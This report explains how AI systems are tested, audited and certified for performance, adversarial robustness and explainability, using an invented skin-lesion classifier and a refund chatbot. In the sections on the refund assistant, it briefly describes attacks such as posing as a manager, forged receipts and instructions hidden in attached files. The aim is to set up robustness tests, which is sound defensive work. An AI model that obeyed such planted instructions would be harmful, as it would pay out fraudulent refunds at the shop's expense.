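# Testing and certifying AI systems for adversarial robustness, explainability and performance

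## What testing, auditing and certifying an AI system mean

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets requirements set in advance. Kettles, aircraft software, medical laboratories and companies' quality systems all go through it. Developers, buyers and regulators are now extending it to artificial intelligence (AI). The properties they assess include performance (how often the system gets its task right on the inputs it will meet in use), adversarial robustness (whether it still gets the task right when someone deliberately manipulates those inputs) and explainability (whether a person can find out what an output depended on). An independent body may certify a system that passes, and a clinic or shop that could not examine the system itself may then rely on the certificate when buying it.

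Two invented systems illustrate these terms. The first is a skin-lesion classifier. A family doctor photographs a mole, a neural network uses the photograph to score how likely the mole is to be malignant, and the doctor refers the patient to a dermatologist if the score exceeds a threshold. The second is a customer-service assistant for an online shop, built on a language model, which is a neural network that produces text. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and can pay refunds up to a set amount without staff approval.

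### Requirements, tests and audits

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. "The classifier shall be accurate" and "the classifier shall flag at least 95 per cent of melanomas in photographs from general practice" therefore both count as requirements, but only the second specifies something a laboratory can measure.

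Every requirement applies to an object, which can be a product, a service, a set of data, a person or an organisation. For the refund assistant, the object might be the language model alone, or the model together with its instructions, the order database and the code that pays the refunds. The shop would learn little about its refunds from testing the model alone. The object can also be the company that makes the system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, covers the management system, not any individual AI product.

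A test uses a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of the object being assessed. The result may be just a number. If the test also has a pass or fail rule for deciding whether the object meets one stated requirement, it is a conformance test. An audit is broader. The auditor collects relevant information about the object, evaluates it objectively and determines how far the object meets the requirements, which must be set before the audit begins.

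*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between testing and auditing with an image classifier. The developer claims that the classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a given severity. To test the claim, a laboratory adds the noise and measures the accuracy. An auditor judges whether that measurement, together with logs, documentation and development records, supports the claim. The auditor also has to state the limits of the judgement, because evidence about noise does not show that the classifier can handle fog or blur, let alone a deliberate attack.

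After the evidence is collected, someone reviews it, decides whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements, and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC 17000 calls this last step attestation. The statement covers only specified objects and characteristics, and it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

### First, second and third parties

The name of an attestation depends on who issues it. The first party is the provider of the object, and its attestation is called a declaration. The second party is a person or organisation with a user interest in the object, typically a buyer, and the standard has no word for its attestation. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object, and only a third party can certify. If the vendor of the refund assistant tries to trick it, that is first-party testing, while the shop's own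 trial before purchase is second-party testing. An outside consultancy that works on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control still counts as first party, whatever name is on the report. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the American standards institute NIST, puts government in a separate category because of its role in regulation.

By these definitions, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then a world association of accreditation bodies, objected to the term in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), because a company that "certifies" its own quality system has only made a claim about itself. The term is still used in AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* applies it to its own assessment of a system for recognising emotions in faces, which used a catalogue of criteria from the Fraunhofer research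 institutes. The paper concedes that this is not the conformity assessment required by the EU's AI Act. In ISO/IEC terms, the assessment could at most have led to a declaration.

A manufacturer's own declaration can still provide some assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes EU product rules under which manufacturers of many goods may declare conformity themselves if they test against harmonised standards, keep the technical documentation and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. For high-risk products, a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state, must also review the design and run tests. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, similarly says that assessment should be more independent when non-compliance poses a greater risk, but that too heavy a procedure raises costs and delays the product.

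### The chain from requirement to buyer

Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion classifier wants a certificate. Long before it applies, a legislature has required such systems to be accurate and robust, and a standards organisation has, or should have, worked out what that means and how to test it. A scheme owner decides which objects the scheme covers, which requirements apply and what method the assessors follow. The owner can be a public authority, a trade association or the certification body itself. A test laboratory runs the tests and reports the results. The certification body reviews the report, decides, and issues the certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. It may also repeat parts of the assessment at intervals, which the standard calls surveillance. Finally, a regulator admits the product to the market, or a clinic buys it.

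The clinic cannot judge for itself whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent. An accreditation body attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation has run the worldwide arrangement under which they recognise each other's work. The IAF announced this in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) on the day it ceased operations.

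ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or accredit anybody, as *How to verify an accredited certification* explains, so an "ISO-certified" AI company holds a certificate from some other body. *How to become a certification body* says that bodies that certify management systems can choose whether to seek accreditation. A certificate from an unaccredited body may still fit the ISO/IEC definition of certification, though the IAF, in its complaint about self-certification, counted only certificates from accredited bodies.

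Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, arrange much the same chain in five layers, from top to bottom: laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. They assign the measuring tools to universities and industry. They find the middle layers underdeveloped for AI. A law may require an assessment of a system's fairness without naming a method, benchmark or tool for it.

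IT security has used this chain for much longer. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, an accredited laboratory examines a product such as a firewall against a document of claims written by the vendor. A national scheme reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. Patel (2026), who used to perform such evaluations, explains in *SoK* how narrow the resulting claim is. It covers one version of the product in one configuration, measured against the requirements in the vendor's document. It does not cover the next software version or any function that the vendor placed outside the boundary of the evaluation. Certification also does not mean that the product has no weaknesses. Patel recalls a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip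 onto an internal line. A vendor of the refund assistant could draw the boundary around the conversation and leave out the payment code, and the certificate would then be accurate but nearly useless to the shop.

### Why product testing does not carry over directly

A laboratory that tests kettles takes several from the production line because one may differ from the next. Copies of a program are identical, but their inputs vary. Engineers of conventional software can narrow down which inputs to test by reading the design. If a shop's refund code has a rule rejecting orders older than 30 days, they can learn most of what they need to know about that rule by testing one order at 30 days and another at 31. A language model that has learned the shop's refund policy from text has no such rule in its code for engineers to read.

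A neural network contains parameters, numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted on example data. There are often more than 100 million of them, according to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by the German information-security office, technical inspection bodies and researchers. Current language models have far more. The developer chooses the data and settings and starts again if the results disappoint, guided by experience and intuition rather than a defined design process. As a result, a basic method of software certification does not work for neural networks. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network has nothing to trace requirements to, since the requirements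 document specifies neither the training process nor the parameters. The paper quotes an earlier aviation study that describes the link between requirement and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

A failed test therefore means something different for an AI system. Wiesbrock (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the error in the code and repair it. The developer can retrain the network with the misclassified picture, but retraining changes parameters that the network also uses to classify every other picture.

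A laboratory also cannot test every possible input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless speckle, but that is of limited help because nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that show skin. The assistant's inputs are whole conversations, which cannot all be tested either.

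The specification is also missing. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes what software engineers call the oracle problem, in which no one knows the correct output in advance for most inputs to a learned component. Finding out whether a mole is cancerous may take a biopsy, so photographs with a confirmed diagnosis come disproportionately from patients whom a doctor already suspected of having cancer. A dozen replies to an angry customer's message might be acceptable.

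*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that machine-learning systems lack the deterministic behavior that conventional testing assumes. This is true of most language-model applications, which choose words partly at random. The assistant might grant a refund for a complaint one day and refuse it for the same complaint the next, so a single test run shows very little about how it will behave. But the claim doesn't hold for all machine-learning systems. A classifier with fixed parameters will give the same photograph the same score every time, barring small numerical differences between machines.

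The remaining option is to test on a sample and reason statistically, and the make-up of the sample matters as much as its size. In an example from Wiesbrock, a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its maker has promised 90 per cent accuracy in Germany. One tester draws 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. Another draws 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. At the actual German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7 per cent. Both testers have measured correctly, yet the first would pass the product and the second would fail it. A conformance test for an AI system, unlike one for a kettle, therefore needs a description of the population from which the test inputs come.

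### Two meanings of "certified"

Research papers on neural networks often call a model "certified" or "certifiably robust" when no certification body has been involved. They mean that the model has a mathematical guarantee, which is more clearly called a robustness proof. For a classifier f and a photograph x, the guarantee is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a stated set around x, such as every photograph in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount ε. Owotogbe and colleagues describe methods of this kind as verifying that a robustness condition holds within a defined region of inputs, or holds with a stated probability.

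An AI system can have either a robustness proof or a certificate without having the other. A developer can compute a proof without involving an independent party. The proof shows only that the output stays the same under small changes to the input, not that the output is correct. If a network classifies a melanoma as harmless, there may be a valid proof that it will keep doing so when the picture changes slightly. A certification body can issue a certificate based on sampled tests and documents, without a proof. A certification scheme could require robustness proofs as evidence, but Berghoff and colleagues judged in 2021 that formal verification worked only under very restricted conditions and did not scale to large networks and arbitrary inputs.

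### What a buyer would want attested

An assessor can assess only properties that have been stated as requirements. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for AI certification schemes, lists 25 candidate properties of an AI system, including accuracy, robustness and explainability. According to the draft, a property that nobody can describe in a measurable way will probably have to be dropped because it could not be assessed. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), has a draft with the same title open for public comment until 3 November 2026, and the German accreditation body DAkkS expects the guide to be published in late 2027.

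For the skin-lesion classifier, a clinic would want to know what share of malignant moles the system flags and what share of harmless ones it leaves alone, both measured on patients like the clinic's own. It would need separate figures for light and dark skin because, as Berghoff and colleagues note using skin cancer as an example, a system can do better on average and much worse on a subgroup. For adversarial robustness, the clinic would first have to identify who might attack the system. A practice that earns money from each referral, for example, might alter image files before the network scores them. The attested claim would then be that changes too slight for a doctor to notice do not push a harmless mole over the threshold or a malignant one under it. For explainability, many such products colour the part of the photograph that supposedly drove the score. The clinic needs to know that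 the colouring is faithful, meaning that the score depended on that part and not on, say, a ruler lying beside the mole.

For the refund assistant, performance means deciding refund requests according to the shop's policy. Wrong payouts and wrong refusals need separate limits, since the first cost the shop money and the second cost the customer. The shop would also want to know how often the assistant tells customers about rights or discounts that do not exist. Attacks are a more ordinary concern here than at the clinic. Anyone can open a chat, claim to be the manager, upload a forged receipt or hide instructions to the model in an attached document, and then try again with almost no effort. An attack success rate of one in a thousand offers little protection if a fraudster can make a thousand attempts overnight, so the attested rate has to come with the number of tries the attacker gets.

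Explainability is the hardest of the assistant's requirements to write. When the assistant refuses a refund, it will give a reason that sounds sensible, because language models produce sensible text. The shop needs that reason to be the one that determined the refusal. If the assistant cites a 30-day limit, a tester can change the order date from 40 days ago to 20, keep the rest of the conversation the same, and see whether the assistant now grants the refund.

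## Turning a legal requirement into one that a test can decide

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems are those that could do significant harm to people's safety or fundamental rights. They include medical devices, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, so the maker of the skin-lesion classifier would very probably have to comply. The refund assistant isn't in any of the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement, so the shop would have to write its own requirements into its contract with the vendor.

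The article contains no numbers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. The Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum level.

Suppose the classifier flags 88 per cent of melanomas. Its maker could call that appropriate because family doctors working alone would flag fewer, while a regulator could answer that dermatologists would flag more. Measuring the classifier more carefully would not settle the argument. The outcome matters because, as Owotogbe and colleagues note, a provider in breach may have to pay up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

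### The parts of a testable requirement

Take the requirement that the classifier shall flag at least 95 per cent of melanomas in photographs from general practice. It is far more definite than Article 15, yet two competent laboratories could test the same classifier against it and reach opposite verdicts. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, an assessment of robustness must name the object, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and an acceptance criterion. A performance requirement needs the same parts, and it helps to split the acceptance criterion into a metric, a threshold and a degree of confidence. Written out in full, with invented figures, the requirement could read:

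> Version 3.2 of the classifier, running in the maker's phone app with a referral threshold of 0.30, shall flag at least 95 per cent of melanomas in photographs that family doctors in Germany take of adult patients' moles with ordinary phones. The laboratory shall collect the photographs from practices that supplied no training data. A biopsy or a year of follow-up shall settle each diagnosis. A melanoma photograph that the app rejects as unusable counts as missed. The classifier passes if the laboratory can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true share flagged is at least 95 per cent.

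The object is the app with its settings, because the network alone does not refer anyone. If the maker lowered the referral threshold from 0.30 to 0.20, the same network would flag more melanomas but also more harmless moles, and the old test result would no longer apply. The object is harder to pin down when a company builds its product on someone else's language model, as the refund assistant's vendor probably has. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring systems built this way. The AI Act makes the provider of the finished high-risk system responsible for compliance, but that provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer.

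The expected behaviour has to cover pictures the app refuses to score, such as blurred ones. If refused pictures are left out of the count, the maker can improve the result by having the app refuse difficult ones. The conditions also have to be specified, because a dermatology clinic's well-lit close-ups are likely to be easier to score than a family doctor's phone pictures, and a maker who could choose between them would choose the close-ups.

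The metric here is sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of melanomas that the program flags. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if one photograph in 200 shows a melanoma, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

The requirement also has to specify a degree of confidence because a system can perform better on a sample than it would overall. A classifier whose true rate is 93 per cent should fail, but in a sample of 100 melanomas it would flag 96 or more about one time in six by chance.

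A program that flags every photograph would pass even this long requirement, so the maker needs a second one, for instance that the classifier shall flag no more than 20 per cent of harmless moles under the same conditions. The parties have to agree on both requirements before the laboratory starts, because a maker who can pick the metric after seeing the results will usually find one on which the product did well.

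### Robustness of what, and to what

Robustness is harder to specify than accuracy because people use the word for different things. Tamponi and colleagues quote a technical report on neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No classifier could do this. For example, a mole classifier can't work from a photograph too dark to show the mole. A more reasonable definition requires small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output, but a laboratory would still need to know which changes to test, which outputs to measure and what counts as small.

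Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes that the system has to withstand.

The choice of metric depends on which errors do the most damage. In one example, a filter selects harmless videos for children. Showing a harmful video is worse than withholding a harmless one, so the tester should track precision, the share of selected videos that really are harmless. With a system that detects shoplifters, the shop may put up with false alerts as long as the system catches most thieves, so the tester should track recall, the share of thieves it catches.

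The tester then compares performance under disturbance with the system's normal performance, and the requirement must specify how much deterioration is tolerable. It can limit the drop in performance or set a minimum level under disturbance, and the two rules can give different verdicts. Suppose the classifier flags 96 per cent of melanomas in sharp photographs and 91 per cent in slightly blurred ones. It passes a rule that allows a drop of five percentage points but fails one that requires at least 92 per cent on blurred photographs. A limit on the drop can also favour a worse product. A rival that flags 80 per cent of melanomas in sharp photographs and 78 per cent in blurred ones loses only two points, yet it misses more than twice as many melanomas in blurred photographs as the first classifier. For a medical product, a minimum level is therefore the safer rule, perhaps with a limit on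 the drop as well.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the changes a system must withstand depend on its use case, data and model, so no single list fits every system. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may have no attackers. Software that reads CT scans has to handle different scanners and radiation doses. Noise, blur and weather affect images, while typos, substituted words and changes of style affect text. Some design choices also make a model more fragile. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network during training, tends to improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

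The use case and the data clearly belong in a requirement, but it is less clear that the type of model does. A missed melanoma is just as harmful to the patient when the cause is a network design that copes badly with blur. The type of model can reasonably influence which attacks a laboratory tries, but it should not lower the threshold.

The same six parts can describe a requirement for resisting attacks. The table below does this for a medical practice that alters photographs to earn more from referrals, and for a fraudster who wants refunds from the shop. The figures are again invented.

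| Part | Skin-lesion classifier | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 3.2 in the phone app, referral threshold 0.30 | The language model with its instructions, the order database and the payment code |
| Behaviour | The score of a harmless mole stays below 0.30 | The assistant pays no refund that the shop's policy forbids |
| Conditions | The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 2 of its 256 levels and submit 1,000 altered versions of a photograph | The attacker has an ordinary customer account, can upload files and can start 100 chats |
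| Metric | Share of correctly cleared photographs that the attacker pushes over the threshold | Share of forbidden refunds that the attacker obtains in at least one of the 100 chats |
| Threshold | At most 5 per cent | At most 1 per cent |
| Confidence | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

The choices in the conditions row, including the number of tries, affect the result most. Published robustness results are therefore hard to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that evaluations differ in the attacks used, the severity of the changes, the datasets, the metrics and the acceptance criteria.

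### Checklists that stop short of a verdict

Several groups have tried to break the AI Act into pieces that an assessor can check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) attaches verification activities to each of the Act's requirements. It splits robustness and safety under Article 15 into four parts: resilience and reliability, robustness to attacks, fallback when something fails, and accuracy together with uncertainty. Of the seven activities that cover these parts, the paper classifies five as tests, such as stress testing and red teaming (having people attack the system to find weaknesses), and two as controls, such as making sure that a human can take over.

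A maker can use this to work out what kind of evidence to prepare, but not to determine whether the classifier passes. For robustness to attacks, the assessor checks whether the provider conducts adversarial testing, and a provider whose product failed every test could truthfully answer yes. The only activity listed for accuracy is a check of calibration, or how closely the system's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 1 mole in 200 is malignant and the classifier gives every mole a score of 0.5 per cent, its scores are correct on average but don't help the doctor find the melanomas. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, and an assessor would have to add metrics and thresholds to it.

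Punzi and colleagues instead worked with a partner bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into questions that the developers of a recruitment system can ask themselves. The questions help developers collect evidence and are meant to prompt critical reflection. Such reflection is worthwhile during development, but two people can answer the same question differently.

Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a framework for auditing robustness should cover, such as the scope of the audit, the test conditions, trade-offs with other properties and when to review an earlier conclusion. They derived 43 requirements from 74 of the 2,890 records found in their literature search, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements received what the researchers classed as strong support.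 The practitioners' comments also led to a 44th requirement, about external components and suppliers, which was not rated.

These figures show that practitioners consider the requirements relevant and applicable, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. Agreement is also easy to get in a survey like this, because few auditors would deny that an audit should state its scope. A more demanding study would give two audit teams the same system and requirements and check whether they reached the same conclusion.

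### How harmonised standards fill the gap

The EU addresses the vagueness of Article 15 through harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Experts from industry, society and academia then draft the text in JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in the drafting. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

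Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that follows it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which requirement of the Act. If a standard specified how to measure the classifier's sensitivity and what level to reach, the argument over 88 per cent would largely be settled.

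The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The first standard it cited, EN 18286, sets out how a provider of AI systems should manage quality and covers none of these three. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers who implement it get a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article on quality management. The maker of the classifier could follow EN 18286 in full and still have no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

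The standards for Article 15 are at earlier stages. JTC 21 seems to have first planned a joint document on accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of a series. In DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as "Transparency". DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and the entry for robustness lists no draft. Cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, went to CEN's members in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft.

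EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the remaining steps take. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected its enquiry to start within weeks (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), and the standard became applicable about a year later. At that pace, the Commission could cite the cybersecurity standard around the middle of 2027. The standards for accuracy and robustness would have to reach enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready when the duties for the first group of high-risk systems start in December 2027. The classifier's maker has until August 2028. These estimates are rough because they rest on one standard, and CEN and CENELEC had sped up its process through what they called an exceptional and temporary measure.

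The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. But Legal 500 points out that the legislature set fixed dates, which do not depend on when the standards are finished. Providers may therefore have to comply with Article 15 before any harmonised standard explains how.

Who should write these standards is also disputed. Private organisations draft them, and if they set a minimum sensitivity for skin-lesion classifiers, they would in effect be deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption* (2025) records a non-governmental organisation's complaint in July 2025 that the Commission had not done enough to ensure transparency and accountability in the process. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions,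 opened an inquiry that September. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Tamponi and colleagues complain that copyright restricts access to the standards, which is one reason researchers rely on definitions of robustness from elsewhere. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of the whole European standards system. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that the proposal would add transparency duties and create registers to make standards that support EU law easier to find. It would also cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, and let companies use some intermediate results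 to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished. This last change could help with robustness, but the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

### Should the threshold be fixed for everyone?

A standard can also set the numbers itself. China's GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services, sets minimum sizes for the banks of test questions and the pass rates a service must reach.

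A provider cannot negotiate fixed numbers down, and its engineers know what to aim for before they start. A buyer comparing two products knows that both have met the same minimum. Enforcement is also cheaper, because an inspector who finds a result below the required rate doesn't have to debate what "appropriate" means. A small regulator facing a large company's lawyers would probably value this advantage most.

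A pass rate means little unless we know which questions were asked. Suppose a standard required a refund assistant to handle 90 per cent of 1,000 test messages correctly. If 900 of them were crude attacks that any current model refuses, an assistant could give in to all of the other 100 and still pass. Prescribing the questions as well would stop vendors from filling the test with easy ones, but publishing them would let vendors train the assistant on those exact messages. Keeping the questions secret and regularly replacing them avoids this, but requires a permanent organisation to write them.

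A fixed threshold can also have very different consequences in different places. A rule might require every skin-lesion classifier to flag at least 95 per cent of melanomas and at most 20 per cent of harmless moles. In a family practice where 1 photographed mole in 200 is malignant, a classifier that exactly meets both limits would flag 47 or 48 of the 50 melanomas in 10,000 photographs, along with 1,990 harmless moles, so about one referral in 43 would be a melanoma. In a specialist clinic where 1 mole in 10 is malignant, the same classifier would flag 950 melanomas and 1,800 harmless moles in 10,000 photographs, so about one referral in three would be a melanoma. The clinic might be content with the product, while the family practice might refer more patients than local dermatologists could see.

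This is the strongest reason to let thresholds depend on context, as Tamponi and colleagues want. They also argue that tolerance should be lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. But if the provider interprets the context, it benefits from finding reasons to lower the threshold for its product, and the buyer must again trust the provider's judgment of what is "appropriate". Context-dependent thresholds also make certificates harder to compare, since two products may have passed different tests.

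Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards to limit such arbitrary choices. General standards would supply shared principles and terms. Domain-specific standards would identify each domain's risks and guide the choice of methods. A repository would collect benchmarks, methods that providers propose and lessons they learned, so the guidance would go out of date more slowly than a printed standard. This would help a laboratory find a suitable way to test for blur. It would help less with setting the threshold, because a laboratory cannot work out how many missed melanomas to accept from how others test for blur.

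The two positions can be reconciled by keeping the form of a requirement the same for everyone and letting the thresholds vary by application. A general standard could oblige every provider to state all six parts before testing and to count rejected inputs as errors. A body that does not sell the product, such as a medical regulator advised by dermatologists, could then set the thresholds for skin-lesion classifiers in family practice and raise them as the technology improves. Providers would no longer set their own thresholds, and classifiers used in family practice would not be judged by thresholds chosen for a specialist clinic.

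Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC calls for sector-specific specifications where appropriate. The accuracy standard now in preparation will not be sector-specific, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Portail Qualité also lists documents in progress on evaluating the accuracy of computer-vision and language systems, but these are organised by technology, and a skin-lesion classifier and a system for counting cars both use computer vision. Unless someone writes a standard for skin-lesion classifiers, the maker will propose the 95 per cent itself, and the assessor will have to judge whether that is high enough.

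## Measuring performance: samples, thresholds and error

Once the parties have agreed on a threshold, a laboratory has to test the system on a sample of inputs to estimate whether it meets that threshold. The Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria has been working on this problem with machine-learning researchers in Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes their method. The provider first defines the application domain, which is the population of inputs and conditions the system is meant to handle. The definition must be precise enough for an outsider to draw a sample from the domain. A risk analysis leads to minimum performance requirements, which are thresholds on chosen metrics. The assessor then uses data drawn independently from the domain to test statistically whether the system meets them.

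### What the sample is a sample of

A domain definition describes how inputs arise in use, which technical conditions they must meet, and how to sample them. As with the cats and dogs in Wiesbrock's example, the mix of inputs in the sample affects the score, and it can also hide a complete failure on a minority of inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a program that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The factory paints 80 per cent of its parts blue and 20 per cent red, and the program scores 80 per cent. If the tester picked parts at random, the program may have judged every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester picked equal numbers of each colour, the program must have judged at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly to reach that score, even if it made no mistakes on the blue ones.

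The factory can use the random sample to estimate how many parts the program will misjudge in a normal week, but the sample is of little use to a customer who buys only red parts. The skin-lesion classifier could have the same problem. If one melanoma in twenty occurs on dark skin, a classifier that flagged every melanoma on light skin and none on dark skin would flag 95 per cent overall, the level its maker promised.

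A separate minimum for each group prevents this, but each group then needs a large enough sample, and the number of groups grows quickly. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that balancing a melanoma test set by gender, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. Developers often settle for balancing each property separately. The set may then have the right share of women and the right share of black patients, yet contain hardly any black women.

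People can also read the same domain definition differently. If it mentions "ordinary phones", one laboratory might include a ten-year-old phone with a scratched lens and another might leave it out. Schweighofer and colleagues propose asking how an average informed user would understand the text, an idea they take from product liability law. An assessor can use this test to defend a choice, although two assessors could still defend different ones. TÜV Austria's auditors have also found cruder mistakes, such as testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it was meant for all of Europe, or applying filters to existing pictures to imitate operating conditions that nobody had photographed.

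### Choosing the metric and the minimum

In TÜV Austria's method, each threshold is first based on the business case and the provider's legal obligations, then refined through the risk analysis. For particularly critical requirements, the provider can also demand stronger statistical evidence, depending on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept, although with a skin-lesion classifier patients bear most of that risk.

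Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy involves value judgements, beginning with the choice of metric. Suppose a laboratory tests two classifiers on 10,000 family-practice photographs, 50 of which show melanomas.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged, out of 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Harmless moles flagged, out of 9,950 | 1,990 | 995 |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 90.0% |
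| F1 score | 0.046 | 0.083 |

B has the higher accuracy because accuracy gives an unnecessary referral and a missed melanoma equal weight. B also has the higher F1 score, a popular metric that combines recall with precision (here, the share of flagged moles that really are melanomas). A doctor might still prefer A, which finds three more cancers but also makes 995 more unnecessary referrals. To reflect that preference, the tester could count each missed melanoma as U errors. A then has 2U + 1,990 errors and B has 5U + 995, so A has fewer errors if U is at least 332.

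No laboratory can measure the right value of U. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health system, which is ethically controversial. Setting separate limits for the two kinds of error avoids the need to specify U, but somebody still has to decide how much of each error to accept. If a system must detect at least 95 per cent of melanomas and may raise false alarms on up to 20 per cent of harmless moles, A passes and B fails. If the limits are 90 and 10 per cent, B passes and A fails. Separate limits let a clinic see what was decided, whereas a combined score hides it.

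The minimum also depends on what the product replaces. If a hospital wants to use the classifier instead of yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors, lower performance may be enough. The researchers expect the EU's harmonised standards to leave such choices to providers, so they want providers to document their reasons. An assessor could then at least object to a bad reason.

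The reference labels, the diagnoses the laboratory treats as correct, involve similar choices. If a panel of dermatologists labels the photographs by eye, the score measures agreement with the panel, and a classifier that detects a cancer the panel overlooked is marked wrong. The requirement written out earlier instead bases each diagnosis on a biopsy or a year of follow-up. A melanoma that grows too slowly to be noticed within that year will then be labelled a harmless mole, and a classifier that calls it harmless will be marked correct.

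### Has the system shown that it meets the minimum?

Schweighofer and colleagues work through an example in which the minimum accuracy is 90 per cent and the system gets 94 per cent of the test samples right. To allow for a lucky sample, the assessor starts by assuming that the system is not good enough and calculates how surprising the result would then be. If *a* is the true accuracy across the whole application domain, the two hypotheses are:

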